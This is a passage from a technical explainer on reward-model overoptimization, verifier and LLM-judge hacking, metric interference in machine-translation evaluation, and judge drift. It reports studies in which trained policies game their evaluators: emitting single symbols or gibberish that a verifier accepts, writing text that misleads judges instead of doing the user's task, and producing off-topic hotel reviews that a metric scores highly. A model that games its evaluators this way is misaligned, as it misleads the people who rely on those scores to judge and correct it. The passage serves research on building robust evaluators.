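The best of 16 samples is therefore 1.84 nats from the starting policy. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in real quality followed the curve

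R = d(a − b × d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The choice of evaluator can depend on n. Suppose, for example, that a specialized evaluator has a = 1.0 and b = 0.2, and a general one has a = 0.8 and b = 0.1.

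| Samples per prompt | d | Gain with specialized evaluator | Gain with general evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.53 |

The specialized evaluator gives better results than the general one until d = 2, where they tie. That is 4 nats, or about the best of 150 samples, and beyond it the general evaluator gives better results. The specialized evaluator is therefore the better choice for a hospital tool that picks one of 16 drafts. With the specialized evaluator, quality peaks at about 1,400 samples and then falls, even though the score of the chosen draft keeps rising.

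These coefficients are made up, and a lab has to measure its own. It could have experts rate the outputs that each evaluator selects at several values of n. Two widely separated values are enough for a rough estimate, because dividing the formula by d gives a straight line, R/d = a − b × d. Gao and colleagues did not compare specialized evaluators with general ones. A real specialized evaluator might have both a higher a and a lower b, which would make it better at every n.

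### What a held-out test can reveal

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random error makes the score an exaggerated estimate of the gain. If quality and error both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the expected real gain is

real gain = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the apparent gain is real. Such random error reduces the gain from optimization but never makes quality fall, so the downturn in the curve needs another explanation. The team attributes it mostly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

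A lab therefore learns more about a than about b from a held-out test made of ordinary outputs. But Gao and colleagues found weak support for their hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. However, their reward models all came from one family and learned from the same kind of data, whereas a specialized evaluator and a general one differ in both respects.

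The formula for reinforcement learning was slightly different:

R = d(a − b × log d)

Here the team could use the same value of a for reward models of every size, while b fell as the models grew. A short pilot run would therefore probably reveal little about which of two reward models is safer for a long run. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so the crossing point at 4 nats in the invented example is not a usable limit for training.

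A penalty on divergence kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given divergence the gold judge's score was the same as without the penalty. The penalty acted like stopping the run earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

### How much optimization a small expert dataset supports

The 2022 curve leaves open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published an answer in September 2026. In simplified form, their upper limit on the gain in real quality is

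gain ≲ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

Here σ is the spread of real quality among responses, K is the divergence budget in nats, and M is the number of comparisons. The share p is the fraction of all possible responses that would be candidates for a given prompt. It represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

The limit has two parts because either the budget or the data can limit the gain. A policy with a budget of K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. Even a policy that knew everything about those responses could only choose the best one, and the best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the budget grow as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused,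 and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 15% if p is 1. The suitable budget grows by 2.3 nats, enough for a lab to choose among about ten times as many samples. A lab can't use the rule to find a safe number of samples, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With 1,000 comparisons, the rule would allow choosing the best of about 2,700 samples if p is 1, but of only about 26 if p is 0.01. A narrow domain might have a higher p, since one discharge summary resembles another more than a poem resembles a piece of code. That would favor specialization as long as the requests stay within the domain.

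To test the law, the team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the best result according to the gold judge. For the smallest model without label noise, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact form of the curve. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

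The smallest dataset in the experiment had 300 comparisons for each of two prompts, whereas a hospital's expert dataset would more likely have one or two comparisons for each of several hundred patients. The theory also assumes that the evaluator has no information beyond the comparisons, but a lab that fine-tunes an existing reward model starts with far more.

The same difference in starting points explains why the first 1,000 labels helped much more in one study than in another. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of all sizes were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Zouhar and colleagues got most of their improvement in COMET from the first 1,000 biomedical ratings, but COMET had already learned from many other ratings. At least for a new reward model, reusing a small dataset is no substitute for more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments,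 training on the same comparisons four times worked no better than training on them once, while training on four times as many comparisons worked clearly better.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Mathematics allows a clear test because the correct answers are known. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers, which check a policy's final answer against the correct one. (This is not the team that tested the early fine-tuned judges.) Rule-based verifiers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some correct answers written in a different form, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. The researchers therefore had small language models recheck the answers the rules rejected.

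They fine-tuned one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 of its own judgments that matched GPT-4o's. They used GPT-4o as the standard because it agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa 0.93). On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

The team then used the verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B. With rules alone, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 55.0%. Adding the original verifier raised it to 57.3%, while adding the fine-tuned one raised it only to 55.6% at its best. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct.

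The fine-tuned verifier also failed on other data. On a second mathematics dataset, the policy's best average was 55.5% with the verifier and 58.7% with rules alone. Training on general science questions with the verifier slightly lowered the policy's score on a difficult science test, from 36.4% to 35.9%, while training with rules alone raised it to 41.4%.

Two other fine-tuned verifiers, both built by other teams, held up.

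| Verifier | Fine-tuned to verify? | Precision | Recall | Reward hacking in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 0.68 | 0.49 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.73 | 0.62 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 | No |
| general-verifier | Yes | 0.90 | 0.86 | No |

The least accurate verifier and the two most accurate ones survived, and the one in between failed. Neither accuracy nor fine-tuning alone explains this.

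Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of deceptive wrong answer, one of which began with a sentence claiming that the answer was right. Fine-tuning raised the first verifier's error rate on this kind from 21.7% to 35.0%, but lowered it on meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%. The general-verifier wrongly accepted 22.1% of the answers with a false claim, yet its training runs showed no hacking. The researchers suggest that the original DeepSeek model was not hacked because the policy was not capable enough to exploit its weaknesses. The same may be true of the general-verifier. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a stronger policy would not hack the same evaluator.

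xVerify-3B had the best claim to real robustness. It accepted no more than about 1% of the deceptive answers in any of the six main categories, and throughout training its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

### Judges fitted to a gold judge

Most commercial tasks have no reference answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues studied this harder case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses to general instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores.

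Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges were trained to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained further with a reward for accurate scores. The team used the judges to train three policies on about 117,000 other instructions, for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the results. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

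| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, immediate score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

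Fine-tuning had raised the 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 87.8, but every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately ended in severe reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge rated them lower and lower. With larger judges, the gold judge's ratings peaked higher and declined later. Rubrics written by the gold judge improved agreement but did not prevent the decline, and neither did a divergence penalty at any of the four strengths the team tried.

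Agreement with human labels could not have predicted these outcomes. Training against the judge that scored highest on the static test led to collapse, while training against a judge that scored almost four points lower did not. The two 4B judges scored less than a point apart, but training against them had opposite results.

The high scores in the last two rows are also misleading. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it consistently avoided the user's task and instead wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score. They had already instructed the gold judge to penalize such manipulation, and several further changes to the instructions did not help. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which the team had not used in training. The policy was built from the small Llama-3.1-8B model, yet it scored 89.6% on a public creative-writing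 benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its standards, which would make training against them much like training against the gold judge itself. Specialized evaluators can have the same problem because the people who label their data also have blind spots. A judge that perfectly reproduced three physicians' ratings would reward whatever persuaded those physicians, including a confident summary with an error they tended to miss.

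Experiments with a gold judge cannot detect this problem from scores alone, because they assume the gold judge is always right. Gao and colleagues named this assumption as the main limitation of their work. They also warned that their curves might stop applying once policies could manipulate an evaluator, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. In the 2026 experiment, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped sharply, unlike the 2022 curves. A lab watching only those scores would have mistaken the jump for a large improvement in the model.

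### Prompted judges of different skill

In October 2026, Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested judges that had not been fine-tuned. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was given a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and gave an immediate verdict on whether the solution was right. Wang ran each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge two to four times.

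Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. To measure how deeply a policy fooled its judge, Wang compared the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted before training (F₀) with the share late in training (F):

depth = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong solutions at first and about 86% later, which gives a depth of about 0.8. The table shows the results for that policy, where acceptance is the share of all its answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted.

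| Judge | AUC before training | Acceptance | Policy's accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.09 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.33 to 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.11 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 to 0.94 | 0.33 to 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 to 0.88 | 0.33 to 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.25 | 0.82 |
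| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.33 to 0.33 | 0.37 |

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Judges that discriminated better were generally harder to fool. Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval (−0.94 to −0.14) because there were so few combinations. AUC is only a rough guide, since the policy fooled the Qwen 3B judge noticeably more than the Llama 8B judge even though their AUCs were almost the same.

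The best judge prevented damage but produced no clear benefit. No combination raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 0.04 at any point. To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 0.022, which could be chance, so the judges may have had little to do with its failure to improve. The weaker judges did cause its large losses, however, because its accuracy stayed about where it had started when correct answers were the reward.

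The accepted mistakes looked like ordinary student errors. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the solution.

### When accuracy protects

Accuracy seems to protect an evaluator when the test contains the mistakes that the policy will exploit. Wang measured AUC on the policies' own solutions to the same kind of problem. Training then mostly produced more of the plausible wrong solutions that some judges already accepted, so the AUC test had already covered the relevant weakness.

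In the verifier experiment, the test answers came from a stronger model that was trying to solve the problems. It would rarely if ever answer with a single bracket, so the test could not show that the fine-tuned verifier would accept one. Liu and colleagues likewise tested their judges on responses that other models had written before training began.

Testing an evaluator in the domain where it will be used still helps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved a policy in training. Accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts predicted that improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark whose scores correlated negatively with it. A company therefore has more reason to trust agreement on its own support chats than a leaderboard. But familiar prompts remove only the domain shift, and the policy's responses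 will still change during training. Testing the evaluator on the policy's current outputs is more informative, and retraining it on them is one possible remedy.

### Fine-tuning, size or reasoning?

Fine-tuning a judge is neither necessary for reward hacking nor enough to cause it. Policies exploited Wang's judges, which had not been fine-tuned. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, its scores rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement. In the mathematics experiment, two of the three fine-tuned verifiers were not exploited.

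The strongest evidence against fine-tuning is the comparison of the DeepSeek verifier with its fine-tuned version. Both have the same base model and size, but only the fine-tuned one failed. However, the team trained policies against both versions on just one dataset, and the fine-tuning examples all came from a single solver model's attempts at about 1,000 questions. That narrow set of examples gave the verifier little training in rejecting nonsense, which may be why it failed.

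Specializing a model in a subject can also make it easier to fool. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-72B with a mathematical version of the same size. On average, deceptive answers fooled the general model 1.2% of the time and the mathematical one 12.0%. The 7-billion-parameter versions had similar precision and recall on ordinary answers, but the mathematical one was again much easier to fool. Alibaba had specialized the mathematical models to solve problems, not to judge solutions, so the result may not apply to a judge fine-tuned on expert ratings. Still, a lab that plans to build its judge on a medical or legal model should test for the same effect.

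Larger evaluators are usually more robust than smaller ones from the same family. In the 2022 experiments, b fell as size increased. Larger judges delayed the collapse in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the larger judge reduced hacking in all three families in Wang's. Size is a less reliable guide when comparing different families, since depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect of the policy's size is also unclear. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy exploited its reward model no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but neither could manipulate a judge as the Llama policy did in 2026.

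The evidence on whether reasoning helps seems to conflict. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, reasoning judges did better, and those that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to worse hacking than those that wrote about 200. But among the mathematical verifiers, xVerify, which gave immediate verdicts, was the most robust, and those that wrote out their reasoning were easier to mislead. Huang and colleagues argue that deceptive text in an answer can steer the reasoning before the verdict.

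The tasks may explain the difference. A verifier with a reference answer only has to decide whether two expressions match, so written reasoning adds little and gives deceptive text more to influence. A judge of open-ended responses has to work out what a good response would contain. Even there, reasoning alone did not prevent collapse, which also occurred with reasoning judges that had no access to the gold judge's reasoning. Where reasoning did lead to high scores, the policy reached them by deceiving the gold judge.

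### The missing test in a narrow domain

Two of the three experiments used questions with known answers and the third used a broad mixture of instructions, so none isolates a narrow commercial domain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer, with a model trained for legal reasoning. On 320 held-out questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

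The decline began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. Restricting training to a narrow domain therefore does not by itself prevent such a decline, and the policy could easily imitate legal style. But these figures come from only one trained model, so they cannot establish whether a reward fitted more closely to lawyers' judgments would have prevented the loss.

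To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a base model on one company's labels, then train one copy of the same policy against the original model and another against the fine-tuned version. The company's experts would rate outputs from several points in each run without knowing which evaluator the policy was trained against. For the hospital tool, that might mean a few hundred additional physician ratings. Without such a test, good agreement on held-out summaries is reason enough to let the specialized judge choose among 16 drafts, but not to run long training against its scores.

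## Can the evaluator that improved a system also grade it?

An evaluator that helped to improve a system usually overstates the improvement. A second evaluator trained on similar human labels often overstates it too, though by less. Suppose the hospital tool writes 16 drafts of each summary and shows doctors the one that its specialized judge scores highest. This selection raises the judge's scores whether or not doctors think the summaries have improved.

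Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference: developers use the same or a related metric both to improve a system and to grade it. Normally a metric M scores a system's output h(x) for a source text x and a reference r:

score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or one that shares some of M's errors:

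score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Interference is direct when the metric picks among finished outputs, as in the hospital example, and indirect when the metric changes the model's weights, either by filtering the training data or by supplying the reward. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Their direct case is minimum Bayes risk decoding, a common way to choose a translation. The simplest alternative, greedy decoding, writes one translation by taking the most probable next word at every step. Minimum Bayes risk decoding works as follows:

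1. The translation model writes n different candidates by random sampling.
2. A metric compares each candidate with all the candidates, treating each of them in turn as if it were the human reference.
3. The system averages each candidate's scores.
4. It outputs the candidate with the highest average.

In symbols, where u is the metric's score,

chosen translation = the h_i with the highest (1/n) × Σ_j u(x, h_i, h_j)

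Suppose there are three candidates, and the metric scores A against B at 0.9, A against C at 0.6, and B against C at 0.7, in either order. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, B has the highest average at 0.80, followed by A (0.75) and C (0.65), so the method picks B. The name comes from decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss, and the method picks the translation with the lowest expected loss when nobody knows the true one. This takes a lot of computation, since 20 candidates require 400 comparisons and 128 require 16,384.

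### Wrong dates and hotel reviews

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the translation that a metric rates as most similar to the other candidates, so the chosen translation can contain errors that the metric barely penalizes. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for weaknesses in COMET. They sampled 100 translations for each sentence they translated between German and English. In one case, the source gave 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the translation chosen using COMET gave 1980.

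About 4.5% of the numbers were wrong when the metric was BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained on MQM scores. In correct translations, changing a noun lowered COMET's score by an average of 0.232, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a number by only 0.037. The researchers then retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. They suspect that COMET's encoder represents different numbers too similarly, in which case other metrics built on that encoder could have the same weakness.

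Training a model against a metric can teach it to produce text unrelated to its input. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models to raise the score of one metric at a time. When that metric was BLEURT, the English-to-German model often produced a review praising a hotel's location and friendly staff, whatever the source text was about. Two versions of this review, which differ by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference translation was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." The translation model's training data contained many hotel reviews, which made such sentences easy for it to produce.

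A second metric would have exposed this failure. While BLEURT's score rose by 15%, BLEU fell to zero and COMET turned negative. BERTScore also fell sharply, even though it is built on the same kind of language model as BLEURT and Yan and colleagues found that the two usually move closely together. A second metric is therefore useful for detecting nonsense, but it may still miss a fluent translation with a wrong date.

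### COMET's choices from English into Chinese

Pombal and colleagues tested this subtler case using 20 candidate translations per segment from Tower-v2, a translation model from Unbabel. The table shows average scores for English-to-Chinese translations. Lower scores are better for MetricX, but higher scores are better for the other metrics.

| Decoding method | COMET | BLEURT | XCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
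|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Each metric gives its highest score to the translations selected with it. Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered BLEURT by 0.34 and chrF by 3.48. XCOMET and MetricX also improved, so whether a developer reported an improvement or a decline would have depended on which of these other metrics they used to check the result.

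The fall in BLEURT is a weaker finding than the fall in chrF. In Pombal and colleagues' further tests, chrF fell every time, but BLEURT hardly changed with 50 candidates or with a larger Tower model, and it rose in the other three translation directions.

COMET rose while chrF fell on about a third of the segments, and the two moved in the same direction on 63%. Some disagreement is normal, since the metrics agreed on just over 70% of segments when Pombal and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller Tower model without interference. Interference mainly changed the direction of the disagreements, so that COMET was more often the metric that rose. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average, a difference that would normally mean people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

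chrF is a poor referee by itself, because it also penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference. But the researchers found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT's 2024 competition.

LLM judges have the same problem. Prometheus 2 is a successor to the fine-tuned judge that did poorly on other judges' tests. In Chinese-to-English translation, decoding with Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. The score from InstructScore, another LLM judge, rose slightly.

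### Filtering training data

For the indirect case, the team fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They chose the examples either at random or by the highest scores from CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX.

From English into Chinese, each metric again gave its highest score to the model trained on its own choices, but this bias was small compared with the gain over training on random choices. CometKiwi scored the model trained on random choices at 67.79, the one trained on MetricX's choices at 72.08 and the one trained on its own at 72.99. Training on CometKiwi's choices also raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57, so most of the improvement was probably real. In the other three directions, the model trained on CometKiwi's choices scored best on nearly every metric, and even XCOMET scored it above the model trained on XCOMET's own choices.

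The one bad exception was translation from English into German, where filtering with XCOMET raised the XCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91, while chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. The mild results apply only to filtering. Indirect interference also produced the BLEURT hotel reviews, but in that case the metric supplied the reward throughout training.

### What human raters found

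Researchers had often assumed that the output of minimum Bayes risk decoding could be graded fairly by a metric other than the one used to select it. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this assumption with human raters. The researchers drew 128 translations per segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with various metrics. Raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

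Selecting translations with a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, and in several cases did significantly worse. For instance, raters judged the translations chosen by the reference-free version of MetricX to be worse than the greedy ones. Yet the chosen translations had higher average scores than the greedy ones on two metrics from a different family, XCOMET (84.4 against 82.3) and CometKiwi (78.3 against 76.8).

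In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies, "not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Selecting translations with either MetricX or XCOMET led to a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Using one metric to check the other would not have revealed the error. COMET and CometKiwi belong to the same family as XCOMET but scored that translation lower than the greedy one, so a metric's family is only a rough guide to its mistakes.

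Earlier studies found that people preferred translations selected with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from better fluency, and that the loss of accuracy is more visible now because modern models are already fluent. They also tested whether unfamiliar domains, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, caused the problem, but found no clear effect. Only one person rated each translation, and the sample for each domain was small.

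Combining metrics worked better. The team ranked the 128 candidates by each metric in a varied group, including some that only count words or characters, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found these translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and they were the best in five of the six language pairs. To win, a candidate has to rank well across metrics with different weaknesses. But a system that uses every available metric for selection leaves none for an independent check.

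### Why a second evaluator can share the error

A simple model shows when a second evaluator helps. Suppose evaluator A selects the outputs and evaluator B grades them:

A's score = quality + shared error + A's own error

B's score = quality + shared error + B's own error

If these parts are independent and follow bell curves, choosing the output with the highest A score raises B's score as well, and

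real share of B's reported gain = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(shared error)]

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and each kind of error has a variance of 0.5. Choosing the output that A scores highest out of 20 then raises quality by 1.32 on average, A's score by 2.64 and B's score by 1.98. A's score therefore overstates the real gain by 100%, and B's by 50%.

B's error does not appear in the formula because random mistakes unrelated to A's choices cancel out over many outputs. An inaccurate but independent evaluator can therefore measure the gain better than an accurate one that shares A's mistakes.

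The correlation between two evaluators does not show how much error they share. In the example it is 0.75, but it would be the same if quality had a variance of 1.5 and the evaluators shared no error. Pombal and colleagues report correlations with COMET of 0.75 for BLEURT, 0.67 for chrF and 0.56 for CometKiwi on the English-to-Chinese test. These correlations would suggest CometKiwi as the most independent check of the three, but its score rose after decoding with COMET, while the other two scores fell.

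Learned translation metrics share errors because most use similar models and the same WMT ratings. A lab with only one set of expert annotations is in a worse position. Suppose it has 400 summaries rated by three physicians, and fine-tunes one judge to select drafts and another to grade the result. Using different base models would remove some shared error. But if the physicians rarely noticed a missing drug allergy, neither judge would learn to penalize it, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

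Training each judge on a different half of the summaries would keep the two from learning the same accidental mistakes in individual labels, but both would still learn the physicians' shared habits. Using different physicians for each judge would be better, though it would halve each judge's training data and could not correct for problems that the whole profession overlooks.

A general model that wasn't trained on the annotations is a cheaper second evaluator, but it isn't necessarily independent either. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained against reasoning judges also got high scores from GPT-4.1, which was not used to train them. LLM judges also tend to favor text from their own model family, so a lab should avoid grading a summarizer with a judge built on the same model.

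### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human labels. It estimates the score that the interfering metric would have given if it had not influenced the system. In their main experiment, the interfering metric was COMET:

1. They took translations from a system that had not used COMET to choose its output, and scored them with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
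2. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
3. They scored the affected system's translations with those four metrics and used the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

If the COMET score jumps while the other metrics don't change, the jump doesn't affect the prediction. The correction is incomplete because interference also inflates some of the other metrics, and the method relies on their biases being smaller and partly canceling out.

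The test used WMT's 2024 competition, where a version of Tower that decoded with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to people. The researchers measured how well each method compared Tower with the other systems by soft pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = average over pairs of systems of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Each p is the p-value from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. If the human ratings give 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair counts as 0.72.

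| Method | All comparisons with Tower | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.8277 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.685 |

Replacing COMET with XCOMET or MetricX would have made the comparison slightly worse. MINTADJUST was best in five language pairs, including one tie, but its average advantage over COMET was negligible overall and small among strong systems. From English into Ukrainian, it scored 0.715 to COMET's 0.814. chrF had a poor average but was the best method in four language pairs.

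A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866. This improvement is more useful, but the team found it by trying several versions on the same test data. The method also requires several evaluators with different weaknesses. Translation researchers can download such evaluators, but a hospital lab may have only the judges it built from its own annotations.

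### WMT's own ranking

WMT's organizers faced the same problem in 2025, when they used automatic scores to decide which systems people would evaluate. They had planned to use a panel of LLM judges "to minimize the metric bias" (WMT, 2025), but the preliminary automatic ranking for most languages combined two LLM judges with MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this mixture might still favor systems optimized for its components. Learned metrics correlate highly with one another, and some teams had used GEMBA, the prompting method behind both LLM judges, as a training reward. The organizers said human evaluation would replace the automatic ranking.

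In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair but one, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the human annotators. Shy's developers had trained it with rewards from metrics closely related to those in the ranking, using a larger version of XCOMET and running GEMBA on a different language model. From English into Icelandic, Shy led Gemini in the automatic ranking, but annotators gave it 63.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 77.6. Shy was still a strong system. Annotators placed it level with Gemini from English into Korean, and it was often the best among systems of limited size trained on public data.

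The largest error was in Egyptian Arabic, where Shy again ranked first in the automatic evaluation but got 3.2 points from the annotators, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. The organizers note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The three learned metrics all scored Shy well above GPT-4.1. In the preliminary ranking, the two LLM judges put GPT-4.1 ahead, even though their prompts came from the same method that had helped train Shy, but they still gave Shy 75 and 76 points. Several other systems also got fewer than 4 points from the annotators, so interference cannot explain the whole error. All five evaluators penalized the wrong variety of Arabic far less than the annotators did. WMT kept human evaluation for its 2026 competition.

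## How does a specialized evaluator lose accuracy without anyone noticing?

A specialized evaluator can lose accuracy unnoticed because the usual dashboard shows its scores but not how often people agree with them. Judge drift, the loss of agreement with the intended human standard over time, can begin when newer models write the outputs, users make new kinds of requests, someone updates the evaluator or its prompt, or people change their standard. The average score may look normal in each case, and a check that catches one cause can miss the others.

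### Newer models write the outputs

Suppose the hospital's judge marks each summary as acceptable or not, and the dashboard shows the share it accepts:

share accepted = share good × acceptance of good + share bad × acceptance of bad

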